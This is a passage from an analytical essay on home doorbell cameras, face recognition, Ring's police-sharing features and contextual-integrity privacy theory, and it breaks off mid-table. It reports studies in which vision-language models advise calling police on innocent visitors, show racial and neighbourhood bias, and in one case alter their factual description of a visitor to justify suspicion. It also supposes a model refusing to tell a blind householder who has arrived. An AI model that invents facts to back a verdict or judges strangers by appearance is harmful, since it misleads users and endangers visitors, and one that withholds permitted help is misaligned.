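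Neither the ICO nor the EDPB appears to have commented publicly on the feature. The ICO's advice to householders says that consent is rarely necessary but does not mention face recognition, so readers could easily assume that the same applies to faceprints. The ICO's *Smart doorbells (commercial use)* does mention doorbells that recognise faces, and tells businesses to assess the effects on people before using a smart doorbell. In June the ICO's *Think your smart toaster is just making toast* (2026) advised owners of smart devices to install security updates and wipe their data before selling a device. These steps help protect owners but do not help a courier avoid a scan.

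A courier who complained would probably get little help. An earlier version of the ICO's *Home CCTV systems* called enforcement action against a home camera owner "highly unlikely". The ICO had removed that sentence by August 2026, but it still says that in most cases it can't or won't make an owner move a camera or delete a recording. It now concentrates on complaints that involve serious harm, and says those needing a closer look are reaching a case officer within 40 weeks. If a complaint from a courier who came once took that long, Ring would normally have deleted the video and the unnamed faceprint before the ICO began to investigate.

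## When is it appropriate to record, name and report a visitor?

A householder can have a good reason to record a courier but no good reason to name them, log their visits or share the video. The law treats some of these acts differently, but a lawful act can still be inappropriate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, give the example of photographing someone on a train, which may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity provides a way to judge recording, naming, logging and sharing separately.

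### Privacy as appropriate flow

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argued that public surveillance violates a right to privacy because it breaks the norms about who may learn what in a given setting. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) later restated the theory in full, saying that people have privacy when information about them flows in line with the legitimate norms of its context. Privacy in this sense does not require secrecy. Tenants who give a landlord details of their finances lose no privacy, because both sides expect the landlord to have them.

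Nissenbaum uses "context" to mean a sphere of social life, such as healthcare, education or family, with its own roles, activities and purposes. She warns against treating a context as a place. This matters at a front door because the context there is commerce when a courier delivers a parcel, friendship when Chris comes to dinner, and employment when the cleaner arrives. A customer, a friend and an employer may properly know different things about a visitor, but a doorbell camera films every visitor in the same way.

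Five parameters describe a flow of information. The subject is the person the information is about, the sender passes it on, and the recipient gets it. The type of information might be a face, a name or a time of arrival. The last parameter, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle, is the condition on which the information passes, such as with the subject's consent, in confidence, or because the law requires it. If a description leaves out any of the five, people make different assumptions about it and end up arguing about different situations. Nobody can say whether sharing a video of the courier is acceptable without knowing who will receive it and on what terms.

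A new practice breaches a norm if any of these parameters differs from what the norm prescribes. When a priest repeats a confession, for example, the information is the same, but it reaches someone the norms of confession exclude.

A breach counts against the new practice but doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because they usually represent a compromise that people have already reached, but always following custom would mean rejecting some useful inventions. In the second stage, she therefore compares the old and new practices by asking who gains and who loses, what happens to values such as fairness and freedom, and whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the context.

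The purposes of a context can settle a case that weighing interests alone would leave open. For example, patients who fear that their doctor will pass information on may lie or stay away, which puts their own and other people's health at risk. But the purposes of health care also support telling public health officials about an infectious disease, even if the patient would rather keep it quiet.

### Consent, and being in public

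At a front door, the householder controls the information a home camera collects, but much of it is about somebody else. This is a problem for camera makers' usual treatment of privacy as a matter of consent. That approach has a respectable history, and Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* quotes the legal scholar Charles Fried, who defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves".

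Asking the courier for consent as well would help less than it seems. Nissenbaum (2011) argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that better privacy policies cannot fix consent, because people cannot understand everything relevant to their choice when they agree. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) interviewed five older adults who had been using voice assistants and found that they did not know who could access their data. Five people are too few to generalise from, but a courier with a few seconds at the door would probably understand even less than someone who has lived with the device.

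Nissenbaum treats consent as one possible condition among many. It is sometimes unnecessary, as when a householder looks through the window to see who has knocked, and sometimes not enough, as when a nanny agrees to a bedroom camera because she cannot afford to lose the job.

Nissenbaum argues that a camera changes the conditions under which people are seen in public. This is a reply to another common defence of cameras, that anyone can already see people at a door or on a pavement. The courier can look back at someone watching from a garden, but cannot see who is watching through the doorbell. People have always watched the street unseen from behind net curtains, but they had to be there at the time and could not search last month's visits by typing "brown uniform".

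Shmatikov's slides also include Ruth Gavison's definition of privacy as a limit on other people's access to someone through information, attention or physical proximity. Her definition gives only limited support to the "in public" argument, because being visible is different from being given attention. A courier on a doorstep is close and in plain sight, but most people on the street barely notice them, while a home camera assistant analyses them on every visit.

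### The courier's visit, one change at a time

The baseline is an ordinary delivery. The courier is the subject of the information and, by turning up, also its sender, while the householder is the recipient. The information is that someone has brought a parcel, and the courier shares it on the condition that the courier and householder can briefly see each other. Each later row of the table changes one of these parameters. The norms in the last column are a judgment about what people ordinarily expect on British and American doorsteps.

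| What happens | What changes | Norm at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The householder sees the courier at the door | Nothing | None |
| The camera keeps a video | Condition: a mutual glance becomes a lasting record | People can see who is looking at them, and the moment passes |
| The system names the courier | Type of information: an identity as well as a role | Customers deal with couriers as couriers, and ask if they want a name |
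| The assistant summarises the courier's habits | Type of information: a pattern instead of one visit | Customers do not keep records of a worker's movements |
| The householder tells the courier's employer | Recipient: the delivery company | Customers report problems with a delivery, not everything they saw |
| Police receive the clip | Recipient: the police | Witnesses report suspected crimes and leave ordinary visits out |

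Keeping a video of a visitor is a milder breach than naming or reporting them. Doorbell cameras are now so common that many couriers expect one, and some welcome the evidence.

Whether it is appropriate to name a visitor depends on whether the householder knows them. When a friend visits, the alert "Chris at Front Door" gives the householder only the type of information they would get by opening the door. A courier is a stranger, and saving their face as "Tuesday courier" lets the householder tell them apart from everyone else in the same jacket.

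A summary of someone's habits can break a norm even when every fact in it is harmless. Nissenbaum retells Gavison's story of a priest who mentions at a party that the first person to confess to him admitted a murder. Another guest then arrives and says he was the first to confess to the priest, so anyone who heard both remarks can work out that he is the murderer. Nissenbaum calls this moving up a "data food chain", in which new facts are derived from simpler ones. She says the crucial question is whether the norms for the simple facts are good enough for the new ones. The norms for simple facts about visitors at a door usually aren't. It is appropriate for a customer to know when one parcel came, but not to learn the courier's working pattern from months of delivery times.

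Her theory is harder to apply at the bottom of the chain. She concedes that signals such as mouse clicks and the output of motion detectors seem to have no meaning of their own, so norms about types of information don't cover them. An unmatched faceprint raises a similar problem, because it is a list of numbers and people have no settled customs about those. It seems better to judge unmatched faceprints by what the system can do with them.

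The row about the employer shows a gap in the five parameters. If the householder sends the delivery company a clip of a parcel going to the wrong address, the company could use it to find the parcel or to discipline the courier for sitting on the wall. The subject, sender, recipient and information are the same in both cases. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a parameter for how information is used, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. The addition would matter a great deal for couriers, whose customers already act as supervisors.

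Real systems usually change several things at once. If the camera uploads its video for analysis, the company becomes a recipient before the householder has read the alert. When the householder later passes the clip on, they become the sender, and the courier has no part in the exchange.

### Ring's network and the change of recipient

Ring is the clearest case of footage leaving the household, because it has connected its customers' cameras to neighbours and the police. The Ring app includes Neighbors, a free forum for local alerts that people can join without owning a camera. Posting a clip there shares it with the neighbourhood. If the clip shows a burglar trying door handles, sharing it fits the old norm of neighbours warning each other. A clip of a courier dropping a parcel doesn't serve that purpose, and most of the drivers in earlier interviews objected to public shaming.

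The feed was still growing in 2026. A Wisconsin police department had joined by August (Raflik, 2026, *Fond du Lac Police offering "Ring Neighbors" platform*). Ring would bring the feed to Britain in October, according to a September report (Wilmot, 2026, *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates*).

Ring has changed its rules on police requests for footage several times. Under an early system, according to EFF, police could mark an area on a map and have an email sent automatically to every Ring user inside it. Ring then replaced these private emails with public posts in its Neighbors app, so anyone could see what an agency had asked for. By 2022, more than 2,000 law enforcement agencies had become Ring partners, Biometric Update reported. Ring withdrew the request tool in January 2024 but has since reversed that decision, according to Tom's Guide's *Ring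 backtracks, lets cops once again request video from your doorbell*.

The tool returned in September 2025 as Community Requests. WBUR (2025) reported that Ring runs it with Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. According to Ring's announcement, an agency must give the place and time of the incident, an investigation code and details of the investigation. The request appears publicly, and camera owners in the area get a notification. Each owner can share clips or ignore the request. Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests* explains that shared clips go directly into Axon's evidence system. The service was still running in late 2026.

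These conditions keep Community Requests fairly close to an established norm. Police have long knocked on doors after a serious crime to ask whether anyone saw anything, and a request limited to one place and time is the same question in another form. *Smile, You’re on Neighborhood Watch* explains the appeal with the line "We are not being forced into surveillance; we’re volunteering for it." That is true of the people who own the cameras, but the courier in the clip did not volunteer and may never learn that the police have it.

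Ring (2026) gives a strong example of how sharing footage can help police. After a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, seven neighbours answered a request from the police in Providence, Rhode Island, within hours. According to Ring, one of their videos led to a new key witness, who helped police identify the suspect's car. The neighbours shared 168 videos in total, so most presumably showed people who had nothing to do with the shooting. Few of those people would object while a gunman was at large, but sharing that much footage would be hard to defend in a search for a stolen bicycle.

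The best-known proposal, which never took effect, came from Ring and Flock Safety. Flock sells systems that read number plates, log when and where each car passed, and alert police to cars on a "hot list". In October 2025, the two companies announced a plan to let police agencies send Community Requests through Flock's software. Ring promised that the existing rules would apply and that owners could still refuse.

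Ring then advertised its lost-dog search feature during the Super Bowl in February 2026, which caused a public outcry over surveillance. Ring and Flock cancelled their planned integration on 12 February. Ring said the work would have taken more time and resources than expected. Both companies said that no customer's video had reached Flock, and *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (Flock Safety, 2026) described the decision as best for each company's customers. Fortune (2026) reported that cities later suspended or ended their own Flock contracts, although the advertisement had featured only Ring's technology.

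The Flock plan changed very little on paper. The police would still have been the recipient, and the householder would still have decided whether to send anything. People objected because the police could later combine a clip of a visitor with a log of number plates. The objection was reasonable, but a list of the five parameters at the moment of sharing would not have included it, because it concerned a possible future use.

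Ring still runs Search Party, the feature in the advertisement, and has expanded it. When someone reports a missing dog, it scans video from participating outdoor cameras for a match, and the camera's owner can decide whether to share what it finds. It can also look for wildfires. Consumer Reports confirms that it is on by default. In The Verge's *Ring’s new Search Party feature is on by default* (2025), a reviewer planned to keep using it but thought Ring should have asked before turning it on.

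Few purposes for a camera network are as widely shared as finding a lost dog, and the search is for an animal, not a person. A Ring spokesperson told The Verge that the company's dog-search feature was not designed to process human biometrics and that its footage stays out of Community Requests. Biometric Update reports that privacy researchers see little technical difference between searching a network for a dog and searching it for a person, so the protection for people depends on company policy. A false report of a missing dog could also, in principle, reveal where the dog's walker goes.

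The benefit is real, though small so far. Amazon says Search Party has reunited more than one dog a day with its owner, and the company has opened the feature to Americans without a Ring camera. Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature* calculated a success rate of about 0.005% by comparing 99 dogs found in 90 days with the roughly ten million pets that go missing in America each year. That comparison is unfair to Ring, because nobody used the feature to search for most of those pets, and many are cats. A more useful rate would be the share of searches that found the dog.

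Ring has also changed what it can itself send to the police. Under the older arrangement EFF described, police could take a warrant to Amazon if an owner refused their request. In September 2026 Ring began phasing in a new default, which Amazon calls Throw Away the Key Encryption. Ring uses its copy of the keys to run features such as alerts and, according to its white paper (2026), permanently deletes that copy after 24 hours. Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police* points out that this limits what the company can hand over.

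In its campaign page *Ring = ICE* (ICE is the American immigration enforcement agency), Fight for the Future welcomes the encryption change as a big improvement in security but still objects to Ring's partnership with Axon. The group is right that householders can still choose to share clips with the police under encryption. After the first day, the householder is the main person who can do so, which gives them more control over the footage but gives the courier no control.

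### What surveys find

To measure privacy norms in smart homes, Apthorpe and colleagues combined devices, types of information, recipients and conditions into 3,840 information flows and asked 1,731 American adults how acceptable they were (*Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, 2018). The owner's consent made flows more acceptable, while advertising and indefinite storage made them less so. Abdi and colleagues later applied the method to voice assistants. *Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises both studies as showing that people's acceptance depends heavily on who receives the data and why.

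Emami-Naeini and colleagues had found a compatible result in *Privacy Expectations and Preferences in an IoT World* (2017), in which 1,007 people judged 380 scenarios involving connected devices. Participants were more comfortable with data collection in public places than in private ones, and more willing to allow uses they found beneficial. This gives the "in public" argument some support, though place was only one of several things that affected people's answers.

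Zhang and colleagues surveyed 412 users of voice assistants in China and interviewed 40 of them. Perceived risk jumped when data left the home network and again when it passed from the service provider to a third party, rather than rising steadily as data travelled further. Users doubted that companies would keep promises to anonymise data, so those promises did little to reassure them about third parties. The pattern held across types of data and demographic groups.

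These studies support the view that a change of recipient should be scrutinised separately. Most people regard a clip that stays in the home as different from the same clip on a police server. But the surveys mainly covered data belonging to a device's owner or user. Apthorpe and colleagues' finding about consent, for instance, concerned owners' permission to share their own information, so it does not show that the public approves of householders consenting on behalf of couriers. A survey of visitors using the same questions would be more useful here, and interviews with workers and guests are a partial substitute.

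### Are the benefits worth the breach?

Security is the main reason people buy these cameras, but the evidence that they improve it is weaker than the marketing suggests. In a 2015 trial with the Los Angeles police, Ring put doorbells on about a tenth of the homes in the Wilshire Park neighbourhood and reported a 55% fall in burglaries, which became its best-known figure. *MIT Technology Review* examined the claim in 2018 and found that burglaries there had later risen again, to an unusually high level in 2017. A single neighbourhood also has few burglaries, so a 55% reduction, such as a hypothetical fall from 20 to 9, could easily be partly due to chance or to the arrest of one burglar.

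The evidence for public cameras is better. Piza and colleagues combined 40 years of evaluations in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019) and found that crime fell by about 13% where cameras were installed, compared with similar areas. The effect was largest in car parks, but crime also fell in residential areas. Cameras that someone actively watched reduced crime more than those that only recorded. Doorbell cameras differ from council cameras, so the 13% figure does not apply to them directly, but it makes a modest deterrent effect plausible. An assistant that sends prompt alerts might also be closer to active watching than an ordinary recorder is.

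Cameras can also help after a crime, as in Providence, although such cases may be unusual. NBC News contacted 40 police departments with Ring partnerships in 2020, and 13 said the footage had led to no arrests. Others could confirm arrests, and many did not know whether there had been any.

All this evidence concerns recording. It gives no reason to think that naming visitors prevents more crime, and a burglar's face is unlikely to be enrolled. But face recognition could warn a householder about one known person, such as a violent former partner, and the benefit might be very great even if many of the warnings were false.

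A more ordinary benefit of face recognition is that it reduces useless alerts. If four people live in a house and each leaves and returns twice a day, the doorbell could send 16 alerts a day about them, making one about a stranger easy to miss. A doorbell that recognises the household's faces can skip those alerts. A camera that can tell a person from a cat or a passing car also avoids many useless alerts, without scanning any faces. It is unclear how many more alerts face recognition removes, because the makers do not publish the figures.

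The strongest case for naming visitors is that it helps disabled people. A blind householder whose phone reads out "Chris at Front Door" learns what a sighted person would learn by glancing through the window. In Nissenbaum's terms, the norms of visiting already allow this type of information to reach this recipient, and the system only restores a flow of information that blindness had interrupted. A written description of a stranger with a parcel serves the same purpose. Someone with a failing memory can ask whether the carer has already come, rather than worry about it all afternoon.

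Little research appears to measure these benefits for home cameras. Cuadra and colleagues' work on voice assistants shows how a helpful device can also expose the person it helps, because anyone with the account's password, such as a grown-up child, can review what an older person has asked. A resident with a poor memory may therefore be a bystander in their own home. They should still be able to get the help, but it matters who holds the account.

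Fairness is also a reason to object to several of the same features. The householder gets security and convenience, while the courier is scrutinised at every door and gets little in return beyond the occasional clip that clears them of blame. A small benefit to the householder can justify a small intrusion on a visitor, but it is harder to see how it justifies a permanent profile.

Whether it is appropriate to record, name and report a visitor also depends on the purpose of the visit. Couriers come to deliver parcels, and monitoring can interfere with the work it is meant to improve, as it did for the food couriers who moved about pointlessly to reassure customers. Visits between friends depend on people feeling free to turn up. If a teenager's friends know that the parents can search for them by name, they may prefer to meet elsewhere.

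These considerations favour recording the doorstep where theft is a realistic worry, and keeping the footage only briefly. They also favour naming people who live in the house or have agreed to be named, most clearly when the householder cannot see or remember them, but they give no reason to keep a stranger's faceprint after the visit. The case for a searchable history of a courier's habits is the weakest, since a single entry is enough to show whether the parcel came. A history of visits is easier to justify for a carer paid by the hour, because an employer may fairly check the hours, provided that the carer knows about the record and can correct it.

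Sharing a clip requires a reason specific to the new recipient. A delivery company can reasonably see the part that shows a parcel going astray. Police can reasonably see footage of a serious crime, and a warrant provides an independent check when they want more than people offer. Neither reason justifies regularly sharing clips of innocent visits.

### Three objections

One objection to the theory is that people come to expect cameras as they spread, and a practice that everybody expects may no longer breach a norm. If so, Ring could defeat the theory by selling enough doorbells. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) offers a partial answer. It examines how technology companies responded to an American proposal that businesses should respect the context in which people provide data. Some took the context to be their own product or business model, so that each new service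 would create the expectations by which to judge it. Nissenbaum insists that the context is the social sphere. The norms of visiting a friend come from friendship, so a doorbell's terms of service cannot change them.

But norms of friendship can also drift. She also replies that the second stage applies to old norms as much as to new practices. She accepts that some customs survive because they suit powerful people, and hopes that a careful evaluation will expose "the tyranny of convention". People can also expect something without approving of it, and the visually impaired people who expected little privacy had often just given up. Still, the objection identifies a real weakness. If established norms get the benefit of the doubt, home cameras may get it too in ten years, so it is somewhat urgent to settle what is acceptable before then.

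Communities also disagree. One street may treat a shared feed of doorbell clips as good neighbourliness, while the next finds it oppressive. Nissenbaum expects norms to vary between cultures and over time, so she can accept that the right answer may vary between streets too. This is awkward for a courier who works across many streets. A partial solution is to look to the context that the courier and the customer share, which is delivery, instead of the preferences of each street. Where people also disagree about the purposes of a context, her theory will not settle the argument, but it does make it more precise. Two neighbours who disagree about "the camera" may discover that they differ only about who should receive the clips.

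The last objection concerns AI systems that are supposed to apply the theory. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine studies that used contextual integrity to assess language models, and argue that the studies applied it inadequately. Many treated privacy as preventing leaks, sharing the minimum, or complying with the law. They also say the studies neglected the stage of judging whether a breach is legitimate. They do not think this makes the studies worthless, and a narrow test can still catch a model that leaks a medical record.

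At a front door, the omission could lead a model to withhold too much or disclose too much. A model trained to withhold anything that looks sensitive might refuse to tell a blind householder that their sister had arrived, because a name and a face are sensitive data. The same model might list a courier's arrival times for the past two months, because a time of day looks harmless. Getting both cases right depends on what the information is for and what the householder could do with it, and a camera's view of the doorstep shows very little of that.

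## How do models decide that a visitor is suspicious?

A camera can show that someone stood at a door for twenty seconds, but not why they were there. A model that calls the visitor suspicious has added a guess about intent. Two models can make opposite guesses about the same video, and a single model can reverse its guess if someone asks it a slightly different question.

The main evidence comes from *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet on 928 short videos that Ring owners had posted on the Neighbors app in 2019. Each video showed one person. The models received up to ten still frames from each video and answered two questions three times each: "Is there a crime happening?" and "Should the police be called?" The developers have since replaced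 all three models, so the results describe models from early 2024.

Paid annotators found a theft, or an actual or attempted break-in, in 39.4% of the videos. But Gemini never answered yes to the crime question, GPT-4 did so in 0.5% of its answers, and Claude in about 12%. This would have served householders badly, since GPT-4 recognised a crime in only four of its 471 answers about videos of thefts.

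Far more of the answers to the police question were yes. Even for videos in which the annotators saw no crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 11.9% of its answers, Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%. Jain and colleagues call this norm inconsistency, which means applying different standards to similar cases.

Some of these answers are defensible, because a person who sees no crime can still have a good reason to call the police, for instance if a stranger is going from house to house looking through the windows. But in one case GPT-4 changed its account of the facts. When asked about a crime, it described the visitor as "simply standing near the door, checking or reading some papers". When asked about the police, it described the same person as lingering suspiciously and "checking through what looks like someone else's mail". The annotators had described the person as waiting for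 an answer at the door.

### How the question changes the answer

Chance explains little of this difference. When a model answered the same question about the same video again, its type of answer changed less than 10% of the time. The wording of the question mattered much more. Asking whether to call the police suggests that there may be a reason to do so. The researchers also told the models to answer yes or no before giving their reason, so a model that had written "yes" then had to justify it.

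In both questions, Jain and colleagues also told the models that the camera had recorded "an unfamiliar person near someone's home". That is true of nearly every courier, but it is also how people begin to describe a prowler. They did not test a version without the word "unfamiliar", so we don't know how much it affected the answers. A home camera assistant could supply the same hint automatically if face recognition finds no match and the maker passes that result to the vision-language model.

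In a later test, *SmartHome-Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied the question. With support from the camera maker Wyze, they collected 1,203 home camera videos of visitors, children, pets and wildlife. They asked six models either whether a video was abnormal or whether it was normal. A consistent model would flag the same videos either way. When OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had to describe the video and explain its reasoning before deciding, it caught 80% of the abnormal videos with one question and 6% with the other. Without those steps, its results differed by only about five percentage points.

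*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews similar findings that models often contradict themselves when moral questions are slightly reworded. A householder who types "Was anyone suspicious here today?" may therefore get a different account of the courier than one who types "Who came today?"

Somebody also has to define "abnormal". The SmartHome-Bench definition includes loitering and "unusual attire that deviates from the norm". GPT-4o condensed the full definition into ten rules for other models to apply. One rule listed unusual attire alongside tampering with locks and forced entry, so a visitor could break it through clothing alone.

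When annotators could not agree whether a video was abnormal, Zhao and colleagues counted it as abnormal, which affected 91 videos. A model that labelled an ambiguous visitor normal was therefore marked wrong. Treating doubtful cases as abnormal is a sensible precaution when an elderly person may have fallen, but much less so when a courier has stopped to check a house number.

### What the models reacted to

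The table shows how often each model in the 2024 study advised calling the police, calculated from the counts that Jain and colleagues published. The figures for GPT-4 leave out its refusals.

| What the annotators saw | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor waits at the door | 9% | 27% | 46% |
| Visitor comes to the door and leaves at once or runs away | 18% | 65% | 35% |
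| Visitor talks to a resident | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| Theft | 28% | 52% | 44% |
| Break-in, vehicle | 56% | 82% | 42% |
| Break-in, home | 78% | 57% | 59% |

Gemini advised calling the police more often about people who came to the door and left at once than about thieves. Some of those people ran away, which may have looked odd, but couriers also leave at once after dropping off a parcel. Claude barely distinguished between guilty and innocent visitors, advising a call to the police in 47% of its answers about crimes and 43% of the others. GPT-4 advised calling the police at the highest rate for home break-ins, but it answered the police question about them only 23 times.

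Jain and colleagues found that all three models were 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to advise calling the police when a video was filmed at night, after allowing for the visitor's activity and other factors. This effect could count against a courier on a late shift, although householders may reasonably worry more about a stranger at two in the morning.

The researchers found no consistent effect of skin tone. Gemini was about six points less likely to advise calling the police about people with darker skin, apparently because it gave more ambiguous answers about them. The other two models showed no clear difference. Jain and colleagues suspect that developers had worked on skin-tone bias because it was already well known.

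The neighbourhood did seem to matter, even though the researchers never told the models where a video came from. After similar adjustments, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to advise calling the police in areas with more white residents. The estimated difference between an area with no white residents and one with only white residents was about 31 percentage points for GPT-4 and about 16 for Gemini. The difference for Claude was smaller and could have been due to chance.

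This result is less solid than the gap between the two questions. Before the adjustments, Gemini advised calling the police about innocent visitors at nearly the same rate in mostly white areas (38%) and other areas (39%). When there was a crime, it advised this more often in mostly white areas. The researchers compared existing streets, so they could not change a neighbourhood while keeping everything else the same. The models may have reacted to gates, lighting or the distance from the door to the pavement, which can all vary with an area's wealth and racial make-up.

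The models' wording also differed between areas. Gemini's answers were more likely to include "casing the property" and a reference to possible burglary tools when the area had a minority of white residents. GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers and a "high visibility vest" more often for mostly white areas. There was an exception, as "house for burglary" was more typical of Gemini's answers about mostly white areas. Even so, a model may recognise one courier as a worker by their uniform but suspect another of planning a crime.

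All the factors the researchers measured, including the visitor's activity, explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the models' advice. Clothing, facial expressions and objects in the picture may account for some of the rest. GPT-4 and Claude gave different types of answer for 77% of the videos they could be compared on, so how a camera judges a courier may depend on which company's model the camera maker chose.

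### One crime in a thousand visits

A false-alarm rate of 38.5% does much more damage at an ordinary door than in the study, because crimes are so much rarer there. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people visit a house and one of them commits a crime. At Gemini's rate, the model would advise calling the police about

999 × 0.385 ≈ 385

innocent people. It advised calling the police in 58% of its answers about crimes, so it would have only a slightly better than even chance of catching the one criminal. If it did advise calling the police about a visitor, the probability that the visitor was committing a crime would be

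(0.001 × 0.58) / (0.001 × 0.58 + 0.999 × 0.385) ≈ 0.0015,

or about one in 660. In the study, 49% of Gemini's recommendations to call the police concerned a video with a crime. The model's error rates are the same in both calculations, and only the frequency of crime differs. Even a model with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about ten innocent visitors for every real crime at this door.

The false alarm rate at an ordinary door is probably lower than 38.5%. People use Neighbors largely to share worries about crime, so even the innocent people in these videos had usually done something that bothered a householder. A uniformed courier delivering a parcel in daylight should look less suspicious. Some visitors may also have had bad intentions that the videos didn't show, in which case the study overstated the false alarm rate. Newer models and differently worded instructions would also change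 the rate, but might not lower it.

GPT-4's false-alarm rate depends on how one counts its refusals. It refused to answer the police question about 81% of the time. If a refusal counts as not advising a call, the rate falls from 11.9% to 2.6%. Jain and colleagues left refusals out because a company could get round them by rewording the question or asking again. They are right that a careless company might do this, but one that left the refusals in place would cause far fewer false alarms.

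SmartHome-Bench suggests that false alarms remained common in the next generation of models. Its most accurate single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 79% of the videos correctly when it had a set of rules and a second chance to check its answer. The published results imply that it still flagged about a quarter of the normal videos. Many of the normal videos showed pets or family life, so this figure is not a false-alarm rate for visitors.

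In one error that Zhao and colleagues describe, a model mistakes the homeowner for a suspicious stranger. They suggest that recognising familiar faces might help. That would probably help the homeowner but not a courier, whose face would still be unfamiliar.

### Does the visitor's race change the verdict?

Real videos differ in the visitor, the house and the street all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these affected a model's judgement. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) instead used an image generator to make sets of four nearly identical pictures, one each of a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Ten of the scenes could be innocent or criminal. For example, a person opening a window could be the homeowner or a burglar.

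When four openly available models had to choose between the two interpretations, Fraser and Kiritchenko found no statistically significant difference between their answers for Black and white people. This counts in the models' favour, although each model gave only 60 answers per racial group.

The same models did show differences when they wrote freely about the pictures. In three of the ten scenes, some of them linked Black men or Black women with crime in ways they did not link white people. All four associated a Black man in an orange prison jumpsuit with crime, but none did so for the white woman in the same clothes. One model invented a gun in pictures of Black people holding a baseball bat or wearing a ski mask. Another described only the white man in the ski mask as suspicious, so the bias was not always against Black people.

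These results are more relevant to a home camera assistant than the multiple-choice ones, because the assistant also writes open-ended text. But several of the instructions were to write a story or a character's background, which leaves more room for speculation than describing a delivery.

Newer models still react to faces. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited the faces in 48 real photographs to produce 480 versions that differed in apparent race and gender. They showed pairs of these to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked which person the user would feel more comfortable approaching. The models tended to choose women, but they differed in which racial groups they preferred. The people in the photographs were doctors, cooks and other professionals at work, so the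 effect might be larger or smaller for a stranger on a path at night.

A study of emergency dispatch suggests that demographic details affect models' judgements more when a situation is ambiguous. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models written transcripts of invented calls and asked them to choose one of five levels of police priority. Some versions mentioned that a suspect was Black or wore Islamic dress, and others changed someone's gender. In calls about violence in progress, these details shifted the priority by an average of 0.015 levels. In ambiguous calls, such as those about loitering or an abandoned bag, the average shift was 0.207 levels, nearly 14 times as much.

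The direction of the effect also varied. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the call's priority when he left a bag at a subway station but lowered it when he stood near a monument. In a call about someone being followed home, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the priority on average. Guey and colleagues think developers may have trained their models especially hard to avoid bias against Black people. A camera seldom shows why a stranger has come to the door, so most visits resemble the ambiguous calls more than the violent ones.

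In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) focused on whether models should make such judgments at all. They showed eight models 1,505 photographs of faces and asked, among other things, whether each person looked suspicious or seemed capable of violence. Nobody can answer those questions from a face, so the expected answer was usually "Cannot tell". On the questions about crime and security, the models gave the expected answer 60% of the time on average. GPT-5.2 did so 86.4% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision only 7.0%.

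A low score shows that a model was willing to judge strangers by their faces. It does not mean that the model accused everyone, because answering that someone did not look suspicious also counted as a mistake. The average gap between racial groups in unfavourable answers to these questions was only 2.1 percentage points, and Khazaie and colleagues conclude that unsupported judgments are a bigger problem than unequal ones.

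None of these newer tests showed models footage of visitors and asked whether to call the police, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of that test with models released in 2025 or 2026. In May, Guey and colleagues cited only the 2024 study on how language models respond to surveillance footage. Mustafa and Husain tested 2026 models on real police video, but their annotators did not record people's apparent race, so the results cannot show whether the models' errors fell more heavily on one racial group. Current models may be much better than those of 2024 at judging a doorstep visit, but there is no direct evidence either way.

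### From appearance to intent

GPT-4's answer about a person holding papers shows how a model can go from describing someone's appearance to guessing their intent. The frames showed only the person, a door and the papers. The model described the person's waiting as "lingering", decided that the papers were probably someone else's mail, suggested that the person might be a thief, and recommended calling the police. An object or action that the model had invented could have started the same chain of guesses.

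Each guess affects the next. A model that describes a visitor as "lingering" is more likely to go on to write about theft than one that describes the visitor as "waiting". These associations come from training data, in which a hooded figure at night probably appears more often in crime stories than in accounts of people coming home from work. The image also shows the visitor's skin colour, clothes and surrounding street, which can lead the model to choose "lingering" before it has written anything about a crime.

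Removing words about race from an alert does not remove race from the judgment. Deleting "Black" from "Black man lurking near door" may spare the visitor some harm, but it leaves "lurking", a judgment that his race may have influenced. In Chen and colleagues' test, the models answered with a single letter, which could not mention race, but their choices still depended on the face. Fraser and Kiritchenko also found that words such as "urban" appeared more often in text about Black people. A filter would have to catch these substitutes too, although they can be innocent in other sentences.

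A filter can even make bias harder to find, because someone who checks only the finished alerts will see no mention of race. A more informative test is to change only the visitor's face in the picture and see whether the verdict changes. Developers can already do this, but a similar test for neighbourhoods is much harder, because nobody can change how white a street looks to a model without also changing its houses, gardens and cars.

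## Does the wording of an alert change how threatening a visitor seems?

A word such as "lingering" may make a householder suspicious of a visitor, and it may also make the model that wrote it more likely to classify the visitor as a threat. Suppose someone stands at a door for 40 seconds and then leaves. A home camera assistant could report the visit in any of these ways.

| Alert | Role | Familiarity | Duration | Intent |
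|---|---|---|---|---|
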